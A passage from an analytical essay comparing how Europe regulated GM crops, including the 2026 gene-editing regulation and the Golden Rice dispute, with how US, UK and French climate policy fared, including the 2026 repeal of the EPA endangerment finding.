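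The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU's halt on approvals had caused "undue delay" in the EU's own procedure. It also ruled against six member states' bans on crops the EU had already approved, because the bans were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. Nor did it fault the EU for requiring approval in advance, so the EU could keep its strict procedure as long as it handled applications without undue delay. Approvals had already resumed by then, so the ruling changed less than either side had expected.

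### Britain asks its public

The British government consulted the public before deciding whether to allow GM crops. For six weeks in the summer of 2003, the organizers of a debate called "GM Nation?" ran or supported about 675 public meetings, and some 37,000 people returned feedback forms. Just over half of these respondents opposed growing GM crops in Britain under any circumstances, and 86% were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food.

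Critics pointed out that the participants had selected themselves. Local groups, many of them already campaigning, organized most of the meetings, and people without strong feelings about GM crops rarely attend such events. For comparison, the researchers who evaluated the debate surveyed a representative sample of the public. Only a little over a third of respondents opposed GM food, about one in eight supported it, and about four in ten did neither.

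The organizers had expected this problem, so they had also recruited 77 people with no previous involvement. They met twice, two weeks apart, and read about the subject in between. They began less certain than the people at the open meetings. As they learned more, they saw more possible benefits, especially for medicine and poor countries, but they also grew more worried about the risks. So the open meetings exaggerated how strongly the country opposed GM food, though it probably was opposed.

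It is unclear how much difference the debate made. In March 2004 the government refused two GM crops, beet and oilseed rape, after large field trials found fewer of the weeds and insects that wildlife eats in the GM fields. It accepted in principle a GM maize that had done better in the trials, but the company behind it abandoned the crop within weeks, complaining about the conditions attached. The government had relied on ecological evidence for the decisions that mattered. This made for better decisions, but it left thousands of participants in the debate wondering why the government had asked for their views.

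### How the EU approves a GM crop

Since 2003 most applications to import or grow a GM crop have gone through the same stages.

1. A company applies through a national authority, and EFSA assesses the risks to health and the environment.
2. If EFSA's opinion is favourable, the Commission drafts a decision to approve the crop.
3. Experts from every member state vote on the draft in a standing committee.
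4. If they do not reach a qualified majority, the Commission can take the draft to an Appeal Committee of more senior national representatives. (Before the Lisbon treaty this second vote took place among ministers in the Council.)
5. A qualified majority in favour approves the crop and one against rejects it. If there is neither, the outcome is "no opinion", and the Commission may approve the crop alone.

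Smart and colleagues collected the results of 118 ballots held between 2003 and 2015, 61 in the committee and 57 at the second stage. The member states reached a qualified majority once, in the committee, so the Commission took nearly every decision by itself.

They also tested whether votes depended on the crop. A statistical model using only the country explained a good deal of the voting at the second stage, with a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of fit from 0 to 1) of 0.44. Adding the year, the plant, its trait, its intended use and where the developer was based raised this only to 0.47. Austria voted against every time, and the Netherlands always voted in favour at the second stage. If governments had been weighing the evidence on each crop, its characteristics should have mattered more. But the votes were not arbitrary. Earlier research cited in the study linked them to ordinary democratic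 influences, namely public fear of GM organisms, the importance of farming and organic farming in each country, and the party of the minister voting.

The voting rules make a deadlock hard to escape. Since late 2014, a qualified majority has required 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, and an abstention counts towards neither side. A 2017 vote on growing two new types of GM maize is an example. GMWatch published each country's position, and adding up the population shares in Smart and colleagues' study gives the totals below.

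| Position | Member states (of 28) | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| For | 8 | 43% |
| Against | 13 | 33% |
| Abstained | 7 | 24% |

Neither side could have won, even with the votes of all seven abstaining countries. The supporters would have had enough of the population (67%) but only 15 states, one too few. The opponents would have had 20 states but too little of the population (57%).

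Little has changed since. In November 2025 EFSA published a favourable opinion on renewing the import licence of a maize that tolerates two herbicides, glyphosate and glufosinate. Member states delivered no opinion on 27 April 2026 and none on 2 June, and the Commission renewed the licence on 29 June. On 8 July the directly elected European Parliament objected. In its resolution, *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026), it accused the Commission of exceeding its powers and complained of a "persistent democratic deficit". Such objections do not bind the Commission. Parliament had passed 74 of them in its two previous terms and two dozen already in this one.

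The resolution criticises EFSA's work as well as the procedure. It objects that EFSA did not require long-term toxicity studies and that its GM panel leaves the assessment of herbicide residues on the crop to others. EU farmers may not use glufosinate, whose approval expired in 2018, and the resolution also argues that importing this maize exposes them to competition from growers who can. That objection does not depend on any disagreement about toxicology.

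In defending another GM maize that Parliament had opposed, the European Commission (2026) reasonably pointed out that EFSA had considered the questions member states raised, and that nobody had commented when EFSA's opinion went out for public consultation. When the Commission authorized a GM sugar beet and renewed its authorization of a GM maize in February 2026, it also said it was legally required to do so, according to *European Commission Authorizes GM Sugar Beet and Renews GM Maize* (2026) by ISAAA, an organization that promotes crop biotechnology.

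The procedure produces tolerable results, because livestock farmers, who depend on imported soy, get feed that EFSA has checked. The way it represents voters is odd, though. A government can vote no or abstain to satisfy voters at home, knowing that the Commission will approve the import and take the blame. CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* calls the Commission's position invidious, since it is an unelected body with the final word on a very political question. The process is reasonable on paper, as each stage is public and follows written rules. But governments have used it this way for twenty years, so voters can't tell whom to hold responsible.

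### Letting countries refuse

In 2015 the EU tried to break the deadlock over growing GM crops by letting member states ban EU-approved crops on grounds other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. That autumn 17 of the 28 countries did so for all or most GM crops, along with regions of Belgium and the United Kingdom. Perhaps more than any other GM rule, this one lets governments be honest about their reasons. EFSA still assesses the risks, and an elected government can refuse a crop because its people do not want it, without having to claim that it is unsafe.

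Smart and colleagues doubted that opt-outs would produce qualified majorities, and the 2017 vote suggests they were right. Italy, Lithuania and the Netherlands, which had opted out of growing the maize themselves, voted to let other countries grow it, as the reform's designers had hoped. But Austria, France and Hungary had also opted out and still voted against. The Commission also proposed opt-outs for GM food and feed, but Parliament rejected them in October 2015, partly because national bans on imports would have broken up the EU's single market.

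### Gene editing and the 2026 regulation

Newer techniques such as CRISPR were difficult to fit into EU law, which regulated crops by how they were made. Breeders had used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations in seeds since the middle of the twentieth century, and Directive 2001/18 exempted those plants because of their long record of safe use. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not extend to plants altered by newer methods. A plant with a single DNA letter deliberately changed by CRISPR therefore needed GM approval, even though plants with many random mutations caused by radiation or chemicals did not.

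The Commission concluded in 2021 that the law no longer suited these plants. Some gene edits are identical to natural mutations, so inspectors can't tell the two apart with a laboratory test or enforce a rule that depends on the difference. The Commission proposed a new law in July 2023. Parliament adopted its first position in February 2024 by 307 votes to 263, with 41 abstentions (Genetic Literacy Project, *Crop gene editing greenlighted by European Parliament*, 2024). After elections and two more years of negotiation, it approved the final text on 17 June 2026, by 431 votes to 201 with 29 abstentions according to the trade publication FoodIngredientsFirst's *NGT update* (2026).

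The new law is the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). It covers plants in which breeders have altered DNA at chosen places or added genes from species that could cross with the plant anyway. Plants with genes from any other source, including nearly all the GM crops now grown, stay under the old rules. The regulation divides the plants it covers into two categories.

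| | Category 1 (NGT-1) | Category 2 (NGT-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Changes that could also arise in nature or by conventional breeding, within limits on their size and number | All other plants the regulation covers |
| Before sale | Officials verify the category, without a risk assessment | Risk assessment and authorization |
| Label | On seed only | On seed and food |
| Can a country ban cultivation? | No special right to do so | Yes |
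| Organic farming | Banned | Banned |

Breeders can't use category 1 for plants they have edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, the two most common traits in the GM crops the public has argued about since 1996. Lawmakers justified this by saying that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". By that reasoning, the restriction should also apply to conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant plants, but it doesn't. The law only partly regulates the final plant rather than the process, although The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* describes it that way. A plant still needs a check, and organic farmers still can't use it, because of how its breeder made it.

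The labelling rule is the most contested part. Bags of category 1 seed must carry "NGT-1" and the plant's identification numbers, and anyone can look the plant up in a public database, but bread made from category 1 wheat needs no label. In 2024 Parliament had asked for labels on these products and for limits on patents. Inf'OGM, a French site critical of GM crops, reports that members of the Green, Socialist and Left groups tried and failed to restore those demands before the final vote. Supporters of the law can answer that nobody could check a label on food, because no test distinguishes an edited plant from a natural mutant. Records could still support a label, as they do for organic food, whose DNA doesn't show how it was grown either.

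The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then the old GM rules cover every gene-edited plant, so nobody yet knows how Europeans will react to the food. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points to gaps in the reform from a plant scientist's point of view, such as the lack of an equivalent route for farm animals and microorganisms.

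The process behind this law compares well with the approval committees. The Commission consulted the public for 12 weeks in 2022, and both Parliament and the member states voted in favour under their own names. Individual countries have less say. Governments that have banned GM crops on their territory can't use the same power against category 1 plants. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) records that the parliaments of Cyprus and Hungary formally objected that the EU was taking a decision that belonged to its members. Gaskell found in 1999 that people cared most about labels and choice, and the 2026 law gives shoppers less of both than the 2003 rules did.

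### A rightful say, or official confirmation of the fear

Defenders of Europe's strict rules see them as democracy working. The small farmers' organization European Coordination Via Campesina says a large mobilization of farmers and citizens won the laws of the early 2000s, and it calls the 2026 regulation a betrayal. The organization has an interest in saying so, but the record supports much of its account. Europeans wanted to know what they were eating, and five governments refused further approvals until people could know this. The EU then passed laws on labelling and tracing. The GM tomato paste also supports this view, because British shoppers bought it willingly while they could see what it was and choose something else.

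Critics reply that strict rules lead people to think there is something to fear. The best direct evidence comes from Gaskell's focus groups, whose participants took a commercial decision by supermarkets as an admission of danger. People plausibly understood special labels and ministers' no votes in the same way. Critics also argue that shoppers had little choice. Many European retailers avoided GM ingredients so that they wouldn't have to print the label, which left little GM food for shoppers who did not mind it or would have liked it cheaper.

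Europe's strict laws cannot have caused the sharp rise in opposition between 1996 and 1999, because they did not yet exist and most GM food in Europe carried no label. Americans had light regulation and no compulsory labels for twenty years, yet 57% of them told Pew Research Center in 2014 that GM food was unsafe. In Vermont, opposition fell after labels appeared. Strict rules may have prolonged Europeans' fear, but nobody can observe how long it would have lasted without them.

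The critics have a stronger case when they argue that the rules did economic harm. Smart and colleagues cite research showing that biotechnology companies moved their work, and the jobs that went with it, to countries with less strict rules. In the 2026 regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU call the older GM law "not conducive to developing innovative and beneficial products". They were arguing for a new law, but it is still a striking admission about their own rules. The size of the lost benefits is much harder to estimate, because most of the crops in question were never planted in a field.

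### Golden Rice

No European committee ever voted to ban Golden Rice, the most famous crop in this argument. It contains added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries where people eat little but rice. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, working in Switzerland and Germany, published the first version in 2000. In July 2021, the Philippines became the first country to permit commercial growing.

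In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals ordered a halt to Golden Rice until the authorities had settled all safety, health and legal issues. Masipag, a group of farmers and scientists, had petitioned with others for a writ of kalikasan, a legal remedy against serious environmental harm. *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* (Philippine News Agency, 2024) reported that the court cited the constitutional right to health. PhilRice (2024), the state institute that develops the rice, acknowledged that the decision revoked the 2021 permit. It appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that the crop could greatly benefit poor communities. The court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

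Supporters of Golden Rice think the delay has cost lives. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India alone had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because the rice was not available. They used a model and assumed that farmers could have been growing the crop since the early 2000s. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover disputed that assumption in 2016. The first version made too little beta-carotene to be much use, and breeders then struggled for years to produce plants that yielded as well as local varieties. Stone and Glover attributed the delay mainly to these problems, although activists did destroy a field trial in 2013.

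That defence applies better to the years before 2021 than to the years since. By then Philippine regulators had found the rice safe and seed was available, so the cause of the 2024 halt was legal. The petitioners used a right they have under Philippine law, and a court heard them openly, which is a fair process by most standards. That doesn't settle whether the halt protected anyone. No one can measure what Golden Rice would do for children's eyesight until enough children have eaten it, and the court's order prevents that for now.

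## How climate law fared when scientists were more alarmed than voters

European governments restricted GM food more tightly than their scientific advisers thought health required, but the American government has done less about climate change than scientists advised. Scientists have called for large cuts in greenhouse gas emissions since the late 1980s. Congress has passed only one big climate law since then, and repealed much of it within three years. Presidents who wanted to act mostly did so without Congress, and the next president from the other party usually reversed their policies.

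### From Hansen's testimony to the first treaty

On 23 June 1988, during a summer drought, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% confident that the recent warming was a real trend and not chance. He said the greenhouse effect was "changing our climate now". Newspapers put his testimony on their front pages, but many of his colleagues thought he had spoken too soon. *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin, 2023) notes that Republicans and Democrats were at first similarly concerned about climate change. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president that year, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".

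Two UN agencies set up the IPCC a few months later. The Reagan administration had pushed for a panel of governments, partly because some officials did not trust independent scientists to stay out of policy. Several hundred unpaid scientists, most of them nominated by governments, write its reports on the physical science, the effects of warming and the ways to limit it. Other experts comment on the drafts, and then governments do. Government delegates then go through the summary with the authors and must reach consensus on every sentence. For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 papers and dealt with about 78,000 comments.

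The first assessment, in 1990, was more cautious than Hansen. It stated with certainty that emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, but said natural variation might still explain the warming so far. That was enough for governments to agree on a treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which Bush signed in June 1992. Its members agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, without specifying what level of warming was dangerous. Rich countries would aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000, but American negotiators made sure this aim was not binding. The Senate approved the treaty that October without a roll call. By 2000, US emissions were more than 10% above their 1990 level.

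### Ninety-five votes to none

In 1995 the IPCC concluded that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate", and governments began negotiating binding targets, which they planned to agree in Kyoto, Japan. In July 1997, before the Kyoto meeting, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution from Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It advised the president not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that required cuts from rich countries unless developing countries took on commitments in the same period.

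Senators could vote for the Byrd-Hagel resolution without doubting the science, since its two conditions for a climate treaty concerned fairness and cost. Most senators thought the Kyoto Protocol met neither condition, and a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The protocol required the United States to cut emissions to 7% below their 1990 level and required no cuts from China or India. Bill Clinton's administration signed it in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate. George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001.

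### A failed bill and an old law

Some Republicans still wanted to limit emissions. In 2003 Senator John McCain co-sponsored a cap-and-trade bill, under which the government would limit total emissions and companies could buy and sell permits to emit. The Senate rejected it by 55 votes to 43. When McCain ran for president in 2008, both he and Barack Obama supported cap-and-trade.

The House passed the Waxman–Markey cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with support from eight Republicans. Egan and Mullin mostly blame Republican opposition for the failure to make lasting climate policy, but in this case they also blame divisions among Democrats, more than one in six of whom voted against the bill in the House. In the Senate, its supporters spent as much effort on doubtful Democrats as on Republicans. The bill died in 2010 without a Senate vote.

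By then the EPA had found another way to act. The Clean Air Act, passed in 1970, requires the agency to regulate pollutants from new vehicles if it judges that they endanger public health or welfare. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that greenhouse gases are pollutants under the Act, and that the EPA could not refuse to make this judgement for reasons unrelated to science. In December 2009 the agency issued its endangerment finding, which covered carbon dioxide, methane and four other gases or groups of gases, and which required it to set emission standards for cars. According to Carbon Brief's *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?*, the agency later relied on the finding to regulate methane from oil and gas sites and to make a similar finding for aircraft.

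Obama also avoided a Senate vote on the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which each country sets its own emissions target. At the last minute, American negotiators had a "shall" changed to "should", because a binding duty to cut emissions might have required a vote, which Obama would have lost.

### The 2022 law and its repeal

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 relied on subsidies for clean power, electric cars and factories, worth about $370 billion by official estimates, and avoided limits and taxes on most emissions. No Republican voted for it. Democrats used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, won concessions that environmental justice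 groups opposed.

Supporters hoped the money would protect the law. Much of it went to Republican districts, and Egan and Mullin noted in 2023 that four solidly Republican states, Texas, Oklahoma, Kansas and Iowa, had 38% of the country's clean-power capacity. They expected that Republican politicians would have to weigh these local interests against the party's position. Some did, including eighteen House Republicans who asked their leaders in 2024 not to abolish all the tax credits, but most of those still in office the next year voted for a bill that ended many of them. Republicans passed the bill through reconciliation, as Democrats had passed the original law, and the vice president again broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate. The new law, signed on 4 July 2025, ended subsidies for electric cars that September and set early deadlines for wind and solar projects.

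The Trump administration tried to cancel grants already awarded from the 2022 law's Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, and Congress then repealed the section that created the fund. On 4 August 2026 the full D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld an order blocking the cancellation. The judges could not agree on a single rationale, and the court kept payments on hold until at least 9 November to give the government time to appeal (Barry and Tigre, 2026, *Climate Litigation Updates (August 31, 2026)*).

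### Why one election can undo a climate rule

Congress gives an agency a power, the agency finds that the power applies, and it then writes rules based on that finding. A new president cannot repeal the statute alone but can appoint a new agency head, who can reverse the finding or the rules by the same procedure that produced them: propose a change, invite comments, publish a final rule and defend it in court. Withdrawing the finding is more drastic than repealing a rule, because it removes the legal basis for every rule that depends on it.

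Statutes are harder to reverse, but how much harder depends on how they passed. If the Senate passed a law with 51 votes under reconciliation, it can repeal that law the same way. A repeal that cannot use reconciliation normally needs 60 votes, and therefore support from both parties. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 by 73 votes to 0, and the Act is still in force. Even the current administration has disputed its meaning rather than tried to repeal it.

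| Measure | How it began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Clinton's administration signed it in 1998, without a Senate vote | Bush rejected it in 2001 |
| Paris Agreement | Obama joined by executive action in 2016 | Trump left, Biden rejoined in 2021, Trump left again in January 2026 |
| Clean Power Plan, limits on power plants | EPA rule, 2015 | The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016; the EPA repealed it in 2019 |
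| Inflation Reduction Act | Law passed by Democrats alone, 2022 | Republicans alone repealed much of it in 2025 |
| Endangerment finding for vehicles | EPA finding, 2009 | The EPA repealed it in February 2026; lawsuits continue |
| Second set of limits on power plants | EPA rule, 2024 | The EPA repealed most of it in September 2026; lawsuits continue |

Courts delay climate rules and sometimes set new limits on what regulators can do. Gridlock in Congress had led presidents to rely on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for climate policy. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not make existing power plants shift generation from coal to gas or renewables unless Congress clearly authorized this.

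### The repeal of the endangerment finding

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump ordered the EPA to reconsider the 2009 endangerment finding. The agency proposed repeal in August and received more than 570,000 comments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. On 12 February 2026, it announced the final repeal and the end of all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. By the time the repeal took effect in April, states, health and environmental groups and some industry groups had asked the D.C. Circuit to reject it, according to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*.

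The EPA's reasons changed between the proposal in August and the final repeal in February. In the proposal, it argued partly that climate science was too uncertain to support the finding, and cited a report by five outside scientists whom the Department of Energy had chosen for a "critical assessment" of mainstream views. In January 2026 a federal court ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a fair balance of views. A timeline by Harvard's environmental law programme lists no scientific argument among the grounds for the final repeal. The agency argued instead that the Clean Air Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects, that new American vehicles emit too little to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile.

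The scientific consensus was strong enough that the EPA retreated from disputing the science and argued over the meaning of the Clean Air Act instead. This may also be the more ambitious choice, because an administration that repealed the endangerment finding over uncertain science would leave its successor free to reassess the science. Harvard EELP explains that if the courts agree the Act never covered greenhouse gases, no later administration could regulate them under it either.

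The opponents rely mainly on *Massachusetts v. EPA*, which they say already settled the question. Several groups have also petitioned the EPA to reconsider because its futility argument used modelling that it published only after the comment period closed. Since 2024 judges have had to interpret statutes independently instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading, which could hurt the EPA, but the composition of the Supreme Court probably helps it. *From Massachusetts to Major Questions*, an analysis published by Georgetown Law, points out that three of the four dissenters in the 2007 case are still on the Court, while none of the five justices in the majority is.

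The case has moved slowly. In April some challengers asked the court to delay the main arguments while the EPA considered their petitions, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. In May a group of young people asked the court to suspend the repeal in the meantime. In August *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), from the blog Watts Up With That?, which takes the other side of the dispute, complained that the court had still not set a timetable for the main arguments. No court had ruled on the repeal by 3 November 2026, according to Jones's *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests* (2026). Jenner & Block's *EPA Endangerment Finding Repeal Upends Federal Climate Regulation* (2026) warned in April that the litigation could take two years or more, so it may still be running at the next presidential election.

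In September 2026 the EPA revoked most of the 2024 limits on power plants, and environmental and health groups sued within days (Gopal 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA's Latest Attempt*). The agency also proposed withdrawing its separate finding for power plants, which produce about a quarter of US greenhouse gas emissions. Twenty-one children and young adults filed another challenge to the repeal on 16 November (Drugmand 2026, *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA*). Their lawyers had lost an earlier case against Trump's energy orders partly because judges thought it too sweeping, so the new case challenges a single decision.

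The EPA says it has no power to regulate greenhouse gas emissions, but the Justice Department has made nearly the opposite argument in the Supreme Court. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, want oil companies to pay for damage from climate change. Supporting the companies, the department told the justices that such cases would let state courts "supplant EPA as the primary domestic regulator" of emissions. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, reported that environmental lawyers saw a plain contradiction. The department can still argue that the Constitution reserves interstate pollution for the federal government, whether or not the government acts. If the Court accepts both positions, the EPA will have no authority over greenhouse gases and local governments will lose their main way to seek compensation in state courts.

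### Who paid for doubt

Opponents of climate policy used publicity campaigns as well as lawyers and votes. From the late 1980s, companies and industry groups paid for campaigns to convince Americans that scientists were unsure what was causing warming. Their internal documents show that some of the people involved knew this claim was false.

The Global Climate Coalition, which oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed in 1989, was the largest early group. In 1995 its own scientific advisers wrote in a draft briefing that the basis of the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied". They also reviewed the main arguments of sceptical scientists and found them unconvincing. The coalition left that review out of the version it distributed and went on promoting doubt in public.

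Other documents set out the strategy. In 1991 coal and electricity companies tested advertisements in several small American cities, with the stated aim of presenting global warming as theory instead of fact. In April 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, with representatives from Exxon and Chevron, drafted a plan to defeat the Kyoto Protocol. The plan defined victory partly as average citizens recognizing "uncertainties in climate science". It soon leaked, and it is unclear how much of it the group carried out. In 2002 the Republican pollster Frank Luntz advised his party to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue".

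The total spent on disputing climate science and policy is hard to establish. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental advocacy group, calculated in 2007 that ExxonMobil had given nearly $16 million between 1998 and 2005 to 43 organizations that disputed climate science or policy. In 2014 the sociologist Robert Brulle identified 91 organizations in what he called the climate change counter-movement, with a combined income of just over $900 million a year. That figure covers all their work, including on taxes and health care, though news reports sometimes described it as spending on climate denial. Brulle could not trace much of the money to its donors.

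Industry also made arguments that did not misrepresent the science. In its best-known advertisements against Kyoto, part of a $13 million campaign in 1997, it told viewers that the treaty was "not global" and would not work. The first claim was true, and every senator who voted that July had endorsed a version of it. Companies were entitled to make this argument, and it may have damaged the treaty more than any of the claims about scientific uncertainty. Egan and Mullin conclude that fossil fuel companies and the conservative movement together hardened Republican resistance to the science, but how far they caused the split between the parties is disputed.

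### Exxon's forecasts and later temperatures

The best quantitative evidence of what Exxon knew about global warming comes from its own projections. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes collected every known projection that scientists at Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, modelled or reported between 1977 and 2003. They digitized the graphs and compared the projections with the temperatures that followed.

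Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate, depending on the test. On average, the company's scientists projected warming of 0.20 °C per decade, plus or minus 0.04 °C, which matches both what happened and what academic and government scientists expected at the time. The study also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than assuming temperatures would not change. The company's projections averaged 72%, while those Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

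ExxonMobil's scientists had also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and correctly estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000. Around that time, the company's chief executives were still calling climate models unreliable and the science unsettled. The study cannot show what each executive had read or believed. But the forecasts came from the company's own staff and contractors, so its leaders had less excuse for publicly doubting the science than a politician who had never seen the forecasts.

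Exxon's scientists published much of their climate research in journals, which is why the contrast with the company's advertising is so damaging. In a 2017 study of 187 documents, Supran and Oreskes found that about 80% of the internal documents and peer-reviewed papers that took a position acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12% of the company's opinion-style newspaper advertisements did, while 81% expressed doubt. ExxonMobil objected that many of the advertisements came from Mobil, a separate company until 1999, whereas most of the early research was Exxon's. That is a fair criticism of pooling the documents, but when the researchers later analysed the companies separately, they still found a gap between what each knew and what it told the public.

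### Britain: a law that most MPs supported

Britain had the same IPCC reports but much less political conflict. In October 2008 the House of Commons approved the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3. David Cameron's Conservatives had campaigned for a climate law and were competing with the Labour government to look greener, so both parties voted partly for strategic reasons.

The Climate Change Act of 2008 required Britain to cut emissions to 80% below their 1990 level by 2050, which Parliament tightened to net zero in 2019. Ministers must also propose a limit on emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period about twelve years in advance. The independent Climate Change Committee advises on each budget and reports to Parliament on the government's progress, but Parliament sets the budget. Companies and investors could therefore plan beyond the next election, and ministers who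 wanted to miss a target had to explain why in public. By 2024 British emissions were roughly half their 1990 level, and the last coal power station had closed. The Act does not deserve all the credit, since cheap gas had begun replacing coal in the 1990s and some heavy industry had moved abroad.

Cross-party support has since broken down. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, delayed a ban on new petrol cars, saying that families should not bear unacceptable costs. In October 2025 his successor as party leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act. Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister who had introduced the net zero target, called this a catastrophic mistake. Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives that was leading national polls at the time, also wants to abandon net zero. The Labour government elected in 2024 still supports the Act, but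 a simple majority in Parliament can repeal it.

Peter Lilley, one of the few Conservatives who voted against the Act, complained with some justification that Parliament had hardly discussed its cost. In 2019, MPs approved the much more expensive net zero target after about 90 minutes of debate, without a recorded vote. Near-unanimity kept British climate law stable for fifteen years, but it also let politicians avoid an argument about who would pay, which their opponents have since started.

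### France: a tax that drivers would not accept

In France, the argument over who should pay broke out suddenly. The country had taxed the carbon in fuel since 2014, raising the rate from €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide to €44.60 in 2018. Emmanuel Macron's government planned another increase for January 2019. That increase and a separate measure to remove diesel's tax advantage would together have added about 6.5 cents to a litre of diesel and 3 cents to a litre of petrol.

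Economists like carbon taxes because they let people find the cheapest way to cut emissions. Many French drivers had no cheap way to do so. They lived in small towns and villages with few buses, and had often bought diesel cars because governments had favoured diesel for decades. Oil prices were already rising, most of the revenue from fuel taxes did not go to clean energy, and Macron had just abolished the general wealth tax. On 17 November 2018 more than 280,000 people, many wearing the yellow safety vests that French drivers must carry, blocked roads across the country. Weeks of protest and some serious riots followed. In early December the government suspended the fuel tax increase, then cancelled it.

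Better information about the tax's effects might have helped to save it, but better information about the science would not have, because most French people already accepted that humans were changing the climate. In early 2019 the economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed about 3,000 people about a different version of the tax, which would return the revenue to all adults in equal shares. Most households would have gained, because richer households burn more fuel, but few respondents expected to gain and about seven in ten rejected it. Those who could be persuaded that they would gain were more likely to approve. But by then many people did not believe what the government told them about the tax.

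Macron then tried a fairer process. In 2019 his government chose 150 citizens by lot to propose ways to cut emissions by 40% from their 1990 level "in a spirit of social justice". They met over nine months and produced 149 proposals, but declined to recommend a higher carbon tax. Macron had promised to pass the proposals on to Parliament or a referendum "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others, which angered many of the participants. Like Britain's GM debate in 2003, the process led people to expect more influence than the government would give them.

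### How legitimate was the record?

American climate rules have been weakest on input, meaning the public's say in them. Their defenders are legally correct that Congress gave the EPA its authority and that voters elected the presidents who used it. But few members of Congress had carbon dioxide in mind in 1970, and Congress rejected or dropped every later bill to cap emissions across the economy. The 2026 repeal has no better mandate, because Congress did not vote on it either and most Americans do not oppose climate action. Inside Climate News' *Are ‘Climate Hushers’ Lurking in the Democratic Party?* reports that most voters prefer a candidate who supports action on climate change but rank the subject 17th out of 25 issues. A president of either party can therefore act against the majority's preference on climate without losing many votes over it. Some Democrats have responded by talking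 about electricity bills instead, and one Democratic think tank advises candidates to avoid the words "climate change".

The EPA followed a better process in making the 2009 finding than in repealing it. For the finding, it reviewed published assessments and answered hundreds of thousands of comments, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the result in 2012. The EPA also invited comments on the repeal, but it supported the proposal with a report from a committee that had met unlawfully, and it added modelling to the final version after the comment period closed. Whether that made the repeal unlawful is for the court to decide. Congress debated the 2022 law openly, and opponents cut it back using the same voting procedure that had passed it, so neither side has much reason to complain about the process.

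It is harder to judge whether the policies worked, because so few of them lasted. The Clean Power Plan never took effect, yet in 2019 American power plants met its 2030 target of cutting emissions by about a third from 2005 levels. Cheap gas had displaced coal, and older tax credits had helped make wind and solar power cheaper. So the damage from each reversal may be smaller than environmental groups say. But markets did not cut emissions nearly as fast in transport or heavy industry, and a company can't rely on a rule that may last four years when deciding whether to build a factory that will run for thirty years.

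Climate policy can be reversed even when the same party stays in power. Democrats control New York State, which passed one of the country's most ambitious climate laws in 2019. In May 2026 the state substantially weakened the law as part of its budget, according to the Climate Law Blog. Distant targets are easy to vote for, and politicians in New York, London and Paris all backed down as the costs drew near.

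### What the IPCC could and could not do

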